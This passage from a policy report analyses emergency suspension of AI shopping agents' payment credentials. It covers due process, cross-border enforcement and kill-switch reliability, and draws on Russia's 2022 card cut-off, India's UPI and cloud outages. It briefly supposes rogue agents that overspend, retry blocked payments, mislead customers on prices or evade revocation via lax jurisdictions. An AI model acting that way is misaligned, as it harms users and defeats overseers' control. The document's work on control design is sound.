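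For most users, the private interest is small because they can still shop with their own cards. If each of 600,000 delayed purchases causes $1 of annoyance, the total is $600,000. But if 1,000 users depend on their agents for medicine and the gap costs each of them $1,000, that adds $1 million. The government's interest is in preventing up to $6 million of bad purchases, a tenth of the $60 million the agents could spend in three days.

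Exempting medicine is worthwhile. If those 1,000 agents can each spend up to $50 a day at named pharmacies, the 100 faulty ones can waste at most $15,000 in 72 hours (100 × $50 × 3), while the exemption avoids the $1 million of harm.

A hearing before the suspension is harder to justify. If it took 24 hours and never reached the wrong answer, it would save an average of $120,000 in needless delays (20% × $600,000). But in those 24 hours the faulty agents could spend another $2 million, or $1.6 million on average given the 20% chance that no fault exists. The agency should therefore suspend first and hear objections afterwards. If the evidence were weaker, and the chance of a fault were below about 23%, holding the hearing first would cost less.

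Courts don't decide these cases by adding up dollars, so a judge might give much more weight to one user's medicine. The speed of review also matters. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted a procedure that could take 90 days to review the suspension of a bank official facing criminal charges. A review that slow would be useless for agents, because the 72-hour order would have ended long before the review did.

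### What safeguards cost in speed

Most safeguards needn't delay the suspension if someone prepares them beforehand. If a tenth of the agents are faulty and spending is steady, each hour of delay costs up to $83,000. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | What the order would include | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Written grounds | The suspected fault, the evidence and the official's name | About 15 minutes with a prepared form |
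| Narrow class | One requestor ID or model version | Minutes if credentials have labels; hours if someone has to trace the agents |
| Automatic lapse | An end after 72 hours unless fresh evidence supports renewal | None at the start, but faulty agents may resume if nobody renews it |
| Prompt review | A decision by a judge within 24 hours of an objection | None if the review follows the suspension; hours if it comes first |
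| Notice | Who gave the order, why, and how to object | None if users get it immediately after the suspension |
| Compensation | Payment from public funds for proven losses | None directly, though officials may hesitate if their own budget pays |
| Exemptions | Medicine, insurance and phone bills, with a low spending cap | None if the list already exists |

The UK's terrorist asset-freezing law of 2010 let the government act quickly on reasonable suspicion, with an interim freeze of up to 30 days, but required reasonable belief for a final freeze. The UK government lists that higher standard among the civil liberties safeguards it added, along with quarterly reports to Parliament and an independent reviewer. A similar law for agents could allow a 72-hour suspension on suspicion, but require stronger evidence and a judge's approval to extend it.

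Compensation matters most when the law shields companies that obey revocation orders from liability. This immunity is fair to a card network that has to act within minutes and can't check the government's evidence. But it also makes the network less careful, because the network can be punished for suspending too few agents but not for suspending too many. Users can't easily recover their losses from the government either. The US Federal Tort Claims Act, for example, excludes claims over officials' discretionary decisions. A law that grants networks immunity should therefore include a public fund to compensate users.

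### Orders agreed in advance

A legislature could authorise a suspension before any emergency, fixing its grounds, maximum length and exemptions. An official would then only have to certify that the conditions were met and name the agents. Companies could set up a similar arrangement by contract, with a card network agreeing to act on a certificate from an independent body.

A lawful power to order revocation would mainly save time. If lawyers need six hours to find a legal basis, the faulty agents in the worked case can spend another $500,000. Card networks could also rehearse an order whose terms they already knew, whereas Canada's banks had to interpret theirs on the day it took effect. Blycha and colleagues liken rules written in advance to an investor's instructions to buy or sell shares at set prices. The investor has still made the decision, even though the trade happens later and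 faster than a person could act.

But nobody can foresee every fault. Blycha and colleagues describe an agent that misleads customers about prices while keeping to its spending limit and list of approved partners. A suspension triggered only by overspending would not apply to that agent. Broader conditions would cover more faults, but they would also let officials stop agents for reasons the legislature never intended. A standing power is tempting to use even when asking the platform to fix the fault would be enough. The Canadian appeal also depended on the evidence for that particular emergency, which a form prepared in advance cannot contain.

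These objections are weaker for a short suspension than for permanent revocation. A sensible law would authorise card networks to suspend designated credentials for up to 72 hours on an official's written certificate. It would exempt users' own cards and forbid deleting the credentials, so that agents could resume quickly after a mistake. If the fault didn't meet the law's conditions, the platform and the networks could still act under their contracts.

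## Making a revocation work across borders

A national law that lets an official suspend agents for 72 hours applies only to companies within that country's jurisdiction, but one purchase can involve companies in several countries. Suppose an Australian regulator orders the suspension of a shopping agent that has begun buying the wrong things. The agent's platform is in India, the user's bank is in Germany, the token service provider is a US card network, and the shop is in Japan.

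| Company | Does the order bind it? | Does the signal arrive? | May it act on the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform (India) | Not unless it does business in Australia | Only if the regulator knows whom to contact | Yes, if its terms of service let it suspend a faulty agent |
| Card issuer (Germany) | No | Not from the regulator | Only for a reason that EU law accepts, such as suspected fraud |
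| Token service provider (US) | Perhaps for its Australian business, but probably not for a German customer's card token | Yes, if the regulator already deals with the network | Yes, if its rules allow it and no other country's law forbids it |
| Shop (Japan) | No | As an ordinary decline, or through a status list that the shop follows | Yes, if its contracts let it refuse the agent |

The German bank has the least freedom. Under the EU rule on blocking cards, a foreign order alone doesn't justify a block, but the evidence behind it may, for example if it shows that someone has stolen the platform's keys. So a regulator that wants help abroad should send its evidence with the order.

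The card network can do the most to enforce the revocation. If it suspends the card token in its vault, the payment in Japan fails even if the other three companies ignore the regulator. Every company along a payment's route must accept it, so any one of them can stop it. The revocation order fails if the agent can find a route on which every company accepts the payment, and a country can create such a route by processing payments domestically.

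### Visa and Mastercard in Russia

Russia began building its own system for routing card payments in 2014. On March 21, a day after the US imposed sanctions over the annexation of Crimea, Visa and Mastercard suspended services to Bank Rossiya and two other banks, according to The Moscow Times (2014). The two networks handled 95% of Russian card payments, according to BOFIT (2015), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. Russia set up a National Payment Card System and gave the card companies until the end of March 2015 to route all card payments made in the country through it.

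Russia also tried to forbid another cut-off. Pepeliaev Group's *Creating a national system of payment cards and other amendments to legislation* (2014) explains that the law barred payment systems from refusing service unilaterally. Foreign networks had to deposit the value of two days of Russian payments with the central bank, which could fine them up to 10% of the deposit for each day of suspension, according to the law firm White & Case (2014). The Moscow Times reported that Visa and Mastercard together processed $1.9 billion a day in Russia, so their combined deposit would have been $3.8 billion and the fine up to $380 million a day. According to BOFIT, the deposit would have made Russian business unprofitable for a company that kept its processing abroad.

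The larger cut-off came in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine:

- On February 26, the national system said that cards from seven sanctioned banks would keep working in Russia, but not abroad or in Apple Pay and Google Pay, according to Interfax's *NPCS to ensure sanctioned banks' Mastercard, Visa cards continue working in Russia*.
- On February 28, Mastercard (2022) announced that it had blocked several financial institutions as a result of sanctions orders.
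- On March 5, both networks announced that they were suspending all their operations in Russia. Mastercard described this as its own decision, which followed from the blocks that regulators had required.
- On March 10, Russian Mastercard cards stopped working abroad. Visa had planned to stop at 12:01 a.m. the same day but allowed one more day, according to Interfax's *Visa extends Russian cards' operation abroad for 1 day, until March 11* (2022).

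The cards themselves didn't change. When a customer paid in a Moscow shop, the shop's bank sent the request to the national system, which passed it to the bank that had issued the card. Bank of Russia's *Visa and MasterCard payment cards continue to operate as normal in Russia* (2022) says sanctions didn't affect these payments because they were processed domestically. When the same customer tried to pay at a hotel in Spain, the payment failed because the hotel's bank could reach the Russian bank only through Visa or Mastercard, which no longer carried the request. Foreign cards stopped working in Russia for the same reason.

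Bank of Russia's *All payment cards issued by Russian banks continue to operate as normal* (2022), dated March 9, says that Apple Pay and Google Pay would become unavailable, even though plastic cards would keep working. Raiffeisenbank told its Russian customers to pay with their plastic cards instead. The central bank gave no technical reason. Apple had already restricted its service, but the card networks' control of the token vaults may have been another obstacle, because phones pay with card tokens. Agents' card tokens depend on the same vaults. If the vaults were an obstacle, a network could cut off a country's agents more completely than it cut off Russia's plastic cards, unless that country had its own token vault.

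Russian banks also overrode the cards' expiry dates. On March 6, Alfa-Bank extended all its Visa and Mastercard cards to December 2028, regardless of the printed date, according to TASS's *Alfa-Bank extends all their Visa, MasterCard cards until end of 2028*. Raiffeisenbank made its cards valid indefinitely. An agent's credential would have the same weakness. Changing the end date on a signed mandate invalidates the signature, but verifiers in a country that objects to a cut-off can agree to ignore the date.

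The networks took five to six days from announcement to cut-off. UniCredit Bank used the time to advise Russian customers who were abroad to make large purchases and withdraw cash before March 10. That was reasonable for stranded travellers, but if the hypothetical platform's 100,000 agents were faulty, five days' notice would let them spend $100 million, and Visa's extra day would add $20 million. A network can act faster when the target is narrow, as in 2014, when one cut off three banks in a day.

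### National payment systems and agents

India has published the most detail about AI agents on a national payment system. Its Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money directly between bank accounts and handled 22.71 billion payments in June 2026. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs UPI, and the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, supervises it. NPCI also runs RuPay, India's own card network.

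In October 2025 NPCI extended UPI Circle, which lets an account holder share limited payment authority, to devices and software. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Delegated Payments On UPI Rails* (2025) describes the rules. NPCI must authorise the software, and the user's bank must check the identity of both the device and the user before each payment. The software can spend at most ₹5,000 (about $53) per payment and ₹15,000 (about $158) a month. Under those limits, the platform's 100,000 agents could spend at most $15.8 million a month, compared with $600 million under their $200 daily caps.

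The rules also exclude payments abroad, so a UPI agent that goes wrong mainly harms Indian users and merchants, and other countries have less reason to want it stopped. But the same agent may also hold a foreign network's credentials. Mastercard demonstrated agent purchases in India using tokens for cards from two Indian banks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI agents start shopping* (2026). To stop an agent that holds both UPI and Mastercard credentials, someone would have to contact both NPCI and Mastercard.

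| Indian system | Status | Who could stop an agent |
|---|---|---|
| UPI Circle for software | Rules issued in October 2025, with access limited to a small group at first | The user, by unlinking it; perhaps NPCI, by withdrawing its authorisation |
| P3P, from the payments company Pine Labs | Live since June 2026 | The user, by revoking the mandate |
| Unified Agentic Protocol | On hold since September 2026 | Perhaps NPCI, through a planned register of agents |
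| RuPay Agentic Protocol | In development | Unclear |
| Stop switch for bank accounts | Draft rule, to apply from July 2027 | The user, for new payments |

The Unified Agentic Protocol could let the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) stop an agent's payments nationwide. Kawale (2026), in *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol*, cites unnamed people who expect a central register of trusted agents. If every bank checked the register before paying, NPCI could stop an agent by removing its entry. NPCI hasn't announced such a command. It also wouldn't see what an agent was buying, so it could exempt pharmacies from a suspension but not medicine bought at a supermarket.

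NPCI planned to launch UPI's AI protocol on September 10, 2026, but postponed it the evening before because the central bank hadn't cleared it. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reports that the unresolved questions include how to protect users and who is liable when an agent goes rogue. The newspaper's sources expect the work to take a few more months.

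P3P is already in use and builds on UPI's existing mandates, which Pine Labs says users can revoke at any time (The Paypers, *Pine Labs launches P3P agentic payment protocol on UPI*, 2026). One of the tools P3P uses, Reserve Pay, sets money aside in the user's account for later payments. Banks limit the amount to about $105 for up to 90 days (Apetrei, *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, 2026). If each of the 100,000 agents had one such reserve, total losses would be at most about $10.5 million, even if no revocation ever reached an Indian bank.

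The central bank's draft stop switch would not stop all payments by agents. Panda (2026) explains in *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments* that a customer could block all new payments from her account and prevent anyone from setting up new mandates, but recurring mandates she had already approved would continue. A weekly grocery agent might therefore keep buying after she pressed the switch. The draft is open for comment until December 14, so the central bank could still extend the switch to agents' mandates.

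It is less clear what Brazil and China plan for agents, or whether either has a separate command for suspending them. Brazil's central bank both runs and regulates Pix, the country's instant payment system, so it could order and carry out a suspension without waiting for another institution. In China, UnionPay handles bank cards, while wallets such as Alipay and WeChat Pay reach the banks through a different clearing company, so a full suspension would have to cover both systems.

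UnionPay also operates abroad, so it can affect cut-offs in other countries. After Visa and Mastercard left Russia, large Russian banks said they were considering cards that combined UnionPay with Mir, Russia's own card brand, according to Interfax. An agent suspended by a US network could similarly keep making payments through a Chinese one if it had credentials for both.

### Ways to carry an order across a border

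Card networks already pass orders from country to country through their contracts. On March 5, 2022, Visa sent a bulletin about its suspension of operations in Russia to card issuers, merchants' banks, processors and agents worldwide (Visa, 2022). Lloyds Bank in the UK relayed the networks' changes to its merchants. This required no treaty because each company had a contract with the next.

Companies at the end of such a chain may do more than the network asked. On March 7, EuroCreditBank in Moldova told customers that its machines would no longer accept Russian-issued cards from any payment system (*Visa payment systems are ceasing to operate in Russia*, 2022). This was three days before the general cut-off and covered more than Visa's cards. A notice about agents should therefore state exactly which credentials to refuse, when to start and when to stop.

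Contracts also do not bind companies outside the network. An Indian bank that handles only UPI payments has no duty to follow Visa's bulletin. Governments could cover such banks by agreeing to recognise each other's revocation notices, so that India would treat an Australian notice like one from its own regulator. This would be fast, but India would also act on notices that Australia issued by mistake. A safer agreement would cover only faults that both countries consider grounds for suspension, such as stolen signing keys, and would require only a short suspension while the Indian authority reviewed the evidence.

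A shared status list with national filters leaves more of the decision with each country:

1. An authority, network or platform signs a notice that identifies the agents by requestor ID, model label or key. The notice includes the grounds and an end time.
2. It publishes the notice on the shared list.
3. Each country's authority sorts the notices into those to apply immediately, those to review first and those to ignore.
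4. Banks and merchants in that country download the resulting national list.

The cost depends mainly on the slowest country. Suppose the platform's agents spend equally in four countries. Three apply a notice within 15 minutes, and the fourth reviews it for a day before applying it. The agents spend about $156,000 in the first three countries and $5 million in the fourth. If all the agents can move their shopping to the fourth country, they can spend the full $20 million. If the fourth country instead suspends them within 15 minutes and reviews the notice afterwards, the total falls to about $208,000.

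Laws that keep payment data within a country could prevent a foreign authority from seeing whether a revoked agent is still making payments. Russia's 2014 law forbids payment companies from giving foreign states information about domestic transfers, and India's rules for UPI Circle refer to similar data requirements. Verifiers could instead return receipts that report only when they began refusing the agent, without naming customers or purchases.

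Bilateral incident channels, in which two governments keep staff on call for each other, are useful when a notice is unclear or possibly forged. But a telephone call can't make a merchant refuse a payment. Connecting every pair of ten countries would also take 45 channels, whereas a shared list needs only ten connections. The best combination would be network contracts for card tokens, a filtered list for everything else, and telephone calls only for disputes.

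### Switching off another country's commerce

A switch that stops faulty agents across borders could also be used to stop a rival country's working ones. Mastercard's account of its 2022 decision shows that a company can withdraw from a whole country without being ordered to. If most agents paid through two US networks, the US government or the networks themselves could halt much of another country's automated shopping. Amrish Rau, the chief executive of Pine Labs, wants India to set its own rules for agent payments, according to Business Standard's *India shouldn't look to West for agentic payment protocols*. Pine Labs sells an Indian alternative, so he has a commercial interest in this.

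Letting each state keep the final decision over its own verifiers, as is usually proposed, protects only payments that don't depend on anyone abroad. In Russia, this kept shops and cash machines working after the card networks left. Domestic payments made with Mir, a Russian card brand, were still exposed when they went through Apple Pay, an American wallet. On March 24, 2022, Apple stopped letting users add Mir cards, and it planned to disable those already added within days, according to Interfax's *Apple ends Apple Pay support for Mir cards* (2022).

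An agent depends on even more foreign companies than a phone wallet does. A state can order its verifiers to keep accepting an agent's credentials, but the agent still stops if a foreign company hosts its model and shuts the model down. A country that controls its verifiers can therefore reliably refuse foreign agents, but it is much less able to keep its own running.

Letting each country decide whether to honor a revocation also lets it protect agents that really are faulty, if its authorities distrust the notice or profit from the agents' sales. This reduces safety, but overriding national decisions would probably reduce it more, because countries would leave the system. The suspension of three banks in 2014 led Russia to build the payment system that kept its cards working at home in 2022. Governments that want cross-border revocation to work in emergencies should therefore limit it to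 technical faults and stolen credentials, and enforce sanctions by other means.

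## Protecting the revocation system against failure and misuse

Attackers have reason to target an emergency switch that can stop 100,000 agents in several countries, and honest agents also depend on it. The switch can be unavailable during an emergency, or its failure can stop honest agents. Someone can also trigger it falsely, and the people who lawfully control it can use it for other purposes.

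### Out of service during an emergency

On June 1, 2018, Visa's European payment system partly failed for ten hours. Computer Weekly's *Visa reveals 'rare' datacentre switch fault as root cause* (2018) quotes Visa's explanation. Visa had two data centres, each able to carry the whole European load. A network device in one of them failed only partially, so its backup never took over, and the faulty centre then delayed the other in taking over the load. Staff noticed at 2:35 p.m. but did not finish shutting down the failing system until about 7:10 p.m. Of 51.2 million payments, 5.2 million failed. The failure rate was about 35% in the two worst periods and 7% the rest of the time.

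Partial failures complicate revocation because a rogue agent can retry failed payments. If 7% of payment attempts failed, 99.5% of its payments would succeed by the second attempt. If 7% of commands to suspend card tokens also failed, the hypothetical platform's first round of 100,000 commands would leave 7,000 tokens active until the platform tried again.

The Bank of England (2019) used its legal powers to make Visa Europe carry out the recommendations of an independent review. Visa also moved its European payments to its global system. Ian Lundberg of Visa told the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2019) that the global system had been unavailable for 156 seconds in 19 years. Since the move, a fault in that system can also stop payments in Europe.

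Engineers may also lock a control while they repair something else. On October 29, 2025, a faulty configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, which Microsoft and its customers use to deliver websites and apps, for about eight hours. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* reports that a software bug had disabled the safeguards that should have caught the change. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Azure Suffers Global Outage* (2025), the outage affected Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, and Microsoft blocked customers' configuration changes during the repair. A platform that relied on a configuration change to cut off its agents would have had to wait. Such a platform needs a second control with another provider, such as a signing service it can switch off itself.

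### An outage that stops honest agents

Entra ID had failed earlier that year when engineers removing duplicate address records deleted a domain that one of its automatic sign-in features needed. The failure lasted from 17:18 to 18:35 UTC on February 25, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes concerning issue with its Entra ID authentication tool* (2025). If the platform's merchants had depended on a status service that failed for those 77 minutes, they would have delayed about $1.1 million of purchases.

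Copies of a revocation service can fail together if they share infrastructure, which weakens the usual defence of running several copies. The Hacker News' *When Cloud Outages Ripple Across the Internet* (2026) warns that identity services often share databases, traffic controls and address systems with everything else in the same cloud. A signed status list reduces this risk because it is easy to spread across unrelated providers.

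Copies can also overload each other. Microsoft 365 has two separate gateway systems so that services such as Teams can move between them when one has trouble. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Teams moved about 15 hours before the failure of November 12, 2026, while nearly 14% of gateway server capacity was already out of service. The extra load exposed a bug that had been dormant since July. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. Barriers between groups of servers failed to contain the problem, and more than 80% of the servers were affected at the peak. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

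Microsoft now plans smaller failure zones and separate blocks of capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). For a status service, this means giving each copy enough capacity to serve all the merchants, including those that retry at once, and paying for servers that sit idle most days.

Testing the copies is also risky. Workday, which runs personnel systems for about 11,500 organisations, was testing its backup site on November 13 when services there connected to live databases. It shut customers out while it checked the data, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*. A platform should still test its backup, but with test agents and no connection to the live list.

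### False triggers

In April 2025, Microsoft wrongly flagged many legitimate Entra accounts as compromised. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes the audit log for one blocked account. At 05:01 UTC on April 19, a component called MACE Credential Revocation reset the date from which the account's refresh tokens were valid. Setting this date to the present cancels every older refresh token with a single change, as an emergency switch should be able to do.

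Microsoft said it had mistakenly stored some users' refresh tokens in its logs and had invalidated them as a precaution. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft Addresses Entra ID Token Logging Issue Alerts to Protect Users* (2025) reports that invalidating them triggered false alerts of leaked credentials during a five-hour period that Microsoft dated to April 20. Hundreds of organisations had accounts locked, and one security provider received more than 20,000 alerts overnight, according to Rambler's *Названа причина массовых блокировок аккаунтов Microsoft Entra*, a Russian report based on the technology site BleepingComputer. Administrators had to unlock accounts by hand.

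Cloudflare made a similar mistake with internet addresses. Some customers bring their own addresses, and Cloudflare announces routes that direct traffic for those addresses to its network. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that a change by Cloudflare unintentionally withdrew some of these routes. A clean-up job had treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew the routes for about 1,100 address blocks, a quarter of the total, and the outage lasted six hours, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

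Cloudflare told customers how to restore the routes themselves, but this didn't work for Laravel (2026), which hosts web applications. The applications were running, but nobody could reach them because Laravel's addresses were locked in a "Withdrawn" state that only Cloudflare could release.

An order to stop agents could go wrong in the same way. If "refuse model X, version 3.2" loses its version number, it becomes "refuse model X" and stops every version. The software should reject an order with an empty field and require the word "all" for a full block. It should also make the sender state how many agents they expect the order to stop, and reject the order if the actual number is very different.

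Both cases were accidents, but someone with a stolen operator key could do the same damage deliberately and time it for the busiest shopping day. Well-documented cases of an outsider or employee setting off a mass revocation on purpose are hard to find, so nobody can reliably estimate how often it would happen.

Limiting how much one revocation order can do at once reduces the damage from accidents and attacks. Cloudflare plans a circuit breaker that detects abnormally fast deletions of routes, according to Cyber Security News. The shopping platform could let one order suspend at most 5,000 agents every ten minutes. A false order would then stop 5% of the agents at first, and staff would have ten minutes to notice before it stopped more. In a real emergency, however, suspending all the agents would take 3 hours and 10 minutes. If a tenth of the agents were faulty, they would waste about $132,000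 in that time. The limit therefore needs an override, which a second person should have to approve.

### How many people should approve an order

With a threshold signature, several people each hold a share of a signing key, and a set number of them must take part to produce a valid signature. Suppose five people hold shares and each responds after ten minutes on average, independently, with many quick replies and a few slow ones (an exponential distribution). The average wait for three approvals is

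10 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3) = 7.8 minutes.

The table also assumes that thieves have a 1% chance a year of stealing any one share.

| Approvals needed | Average wait | Yearly chance that thieves steal enough shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 2 minutes | 4.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 4.5 minutes | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 7.8 minutes | 0.001% |
| 5 of 5 | 22.8 minutes | Almost zero |

The theft figures are too optimistic if all five people use the same kind of laptop or password manager, because one flaw could expose every share. The estimated waits are also too short if the approvers communicate through a service that is down. During the November outage, a team that sent its approval requests by Outlook could have waited all day.

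Three-of-five approval takes 5.8 minutes longer than one-of-five. If a tenth of the agents are faulty and spend steadily, the delay costs about $8,100. If they instead spend their $2 million over 20 minutes, the delay costs about $583,000.

Collecting approvals publicly can warn the target of a revocation and give it time to act. The stablecoin issuer Tether needs several signatures to freeze an address. AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals An Analytical Report* describes a 44-minute gap between a request and the freeze, and estimates that owners moved more than $78 million during such gaps. AMLBot sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has an interest in the problem. A platform can avoid warning the target by collecting approvals privately and publishing only the finished order.

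Deletion is much less urgent than suspension, since a suspended agent can't spend while the approvers consider the evidence. The platform should therefore use separate keys for the two actions. Any one of the five approvers should be able to suspend an agent, but deletion should need three of them, using key shares kept offline. Tether once destroyed almost $196 million of its coins in 24 seconds, according to Bitquery, a blockchain data company. If someone mistakenly deletes 100,000 agents' credentials that quickly, nobody will be able to intervene.

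Resuming agents should also need three approvals, because a thief may want to restart faulty agents as much as to stop good ones. The drawback is that reversing a mistaken suspension takes longer than making one.

### Misuse by the lawful operator

Approval rules don't help if all five approvers work for an operator that wants to misuse the switch. Canada's account freezes of 2022 are the clearest documented case from payments. They lasted up to nine days and are still before the courts.

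Private freezes can last much longer. Bitquery counted 1,303 addresses that Tether froze and later released. Half of those on Ethereum stayed frozen for more than 386 days, and hardly any of the 1,303 had been flagged as criminal. That doesn't prove misuse, because Tether may have acted on a police request that came to nothing, but an innocent owner would still have lost access to the money for just as long.

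Platforms are most likely to misuse revocation of shopping agents for commercial reasons. Zhang and Xu warn that a platform may cite safety as a pretext for excluding agents. They would let a platform suspend an agent for documented faults, such as abnormal load or unauthorised access to data. If the risk was disputed or fixable, a certified agent would get notice, a chance to fix the fault and an appeal.

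A suspension that expires unless the operator renews it limits this kind of misuse, because the operator has to justify it again. But an outage can prevent a justified renewal. A failure as long as Microsoft's in November would last almost as long as a 24-hour suspension, and faulty agents might resume before the operator could extend it. A 72-hour suspension that can be renewed from the first day gives the operator more time to renew if there is an outage.

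A public log of revocation orders would let outsiders notice one that targets a competitor. Each entry would give the operator's name, the grounds, the class of agents, the end time and a hash of the previous entry. If the operator altered an old entry, the later hashes would no longer match, and anyone who had saved a recent hash could prove the change. Merchants would have to refuse revocation orders that lack proof of a log entry, or the operator could issue some secretly. Outside monitors would also need to compare their copies of the log, in case the operator showed different versions to different people.

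The log reveals misuse but doesn't prevent it, and it is one more service that can fail. It could also warn a thief of a coming suspension. The operator can avoid this by logging only a hash of the suspension order at first and publishing the details once merchants have applied the order.

### When the switch is worth having

Let E be the yearly chance of a real emergency and H the harm that the switch avoids in one. Let F be the yearly chance of a false trigger and C the cost of the commerce lost. The switch pays when

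E × H > F × C.

For the shopping platform, assume that:

- a real emergency has a 5% chance of happening each year, and a false trigger 10%;
- a tenth of the agents are faulty in a real emergency, and the switch stops them a day sooner, which avoids $2 million of bad purchases;
- each $100 purchase that an honest agent can't make costs $1, as in the earlier examples;
- a false suspension lasts six hours, like Cloudflare's outage, and blocks 50,000 purchases;
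- after a false deletion, 30% of the returning users still waiting approve their agents again each day, and 10% of all users never return.

Over the first 30 days, the platform loses about 600,000 days of agent activity because of the false deletion. At two purchases a day, that is 1.2 million purchases.

| What the switch does | Harm avoided per year (E × H) | Cost of false triggers per year (F × C) | Result |
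|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes credentials | $100,000 | $120,000 | Loses $20,000 |
| Suspends credentials | $100,000 | $5,000 | Gains $95,000 |

Replacing deletion with suspension therefore makes the switch save more than it costs, assuming each blocked purchase costs $1. The result depends heavily on that assumption, but suspension leaves far more room for error. A switch that suspends breaks even when each blocked purchase costs $20, compared with 83 cents for one that deletes.

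The formula leaves out ordinary outages, which can cost more than false triggers. If merchants fail closed and the status service is down for eight hours a year, they refuse about 66,700 purchases, at a cost of $66,700. The suspending switch still gains about $28,000, but another eight hours of downtime would turn that gain into a loss.

Such outages are common enough to plan for. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that counted 18 major outages at four large cloud companies between January and November 10, 2026. Several hit only one region, so a service with copies in different regions would have kept running through those.

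### One central switch or several partial ones

A central switch stops every agent with one order. Nobody has to find the right contact at 500 banks, and agents can't shift their purchases to whichever operator is slowest to act. The people who run it can also rehearse together and spend their whole budget on protecting one system. If four operators instead each controlled a quarter of the agents, and each had an independent 95% chance of acting within 15 minutes, the chance that all four would do so would be only 81%.

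The argument for several switches is that a failure or an abusive order reaches fewer agents. A software bug at JPMorgan Chase on November 16, 2026, slowed payments for the bank's customers. The bank said that others were affected only when they were party to a transaction with Chase, and the Zelle transfer network kept running, according to Associated Press' *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (2026). With four separate operators, a false order at one would stop 25,000 of the platform's agents instead of 100,000.

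Partial switches can also overlap, so that any one of several operators can stop the same agent. The agent's platform could have its own switch that doesn't depend on a card network. NVIDIA, for example, has designed hardware that monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. Blycha and colleagues report that NVIDIA claims this hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted boundary.

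Overlap makes false stops more common. If three operators each have a 10% yearly chance of a false trigger, the chance of at least one in a year is 27%. For six-hour suspensions, the average cost is about $15,000 a year, much less than the cost of one eight-hour outage. For deletions, it would be $360,000 a year, so no operator should be able to delete alone.

Overlap also makes outages worse if merchants require answers from all three operators before accepting an agent. They could instead accept it if two operators answer and neither reports a suspension. If each service is down for eight hours a year and the failures are independent, two would be down together for less than two minutes a year. This is safe only if the operators copy each other's suspensions promptly. Otherwise a rogue agent could keep paying whenever the one operator that had suspended it was offline.
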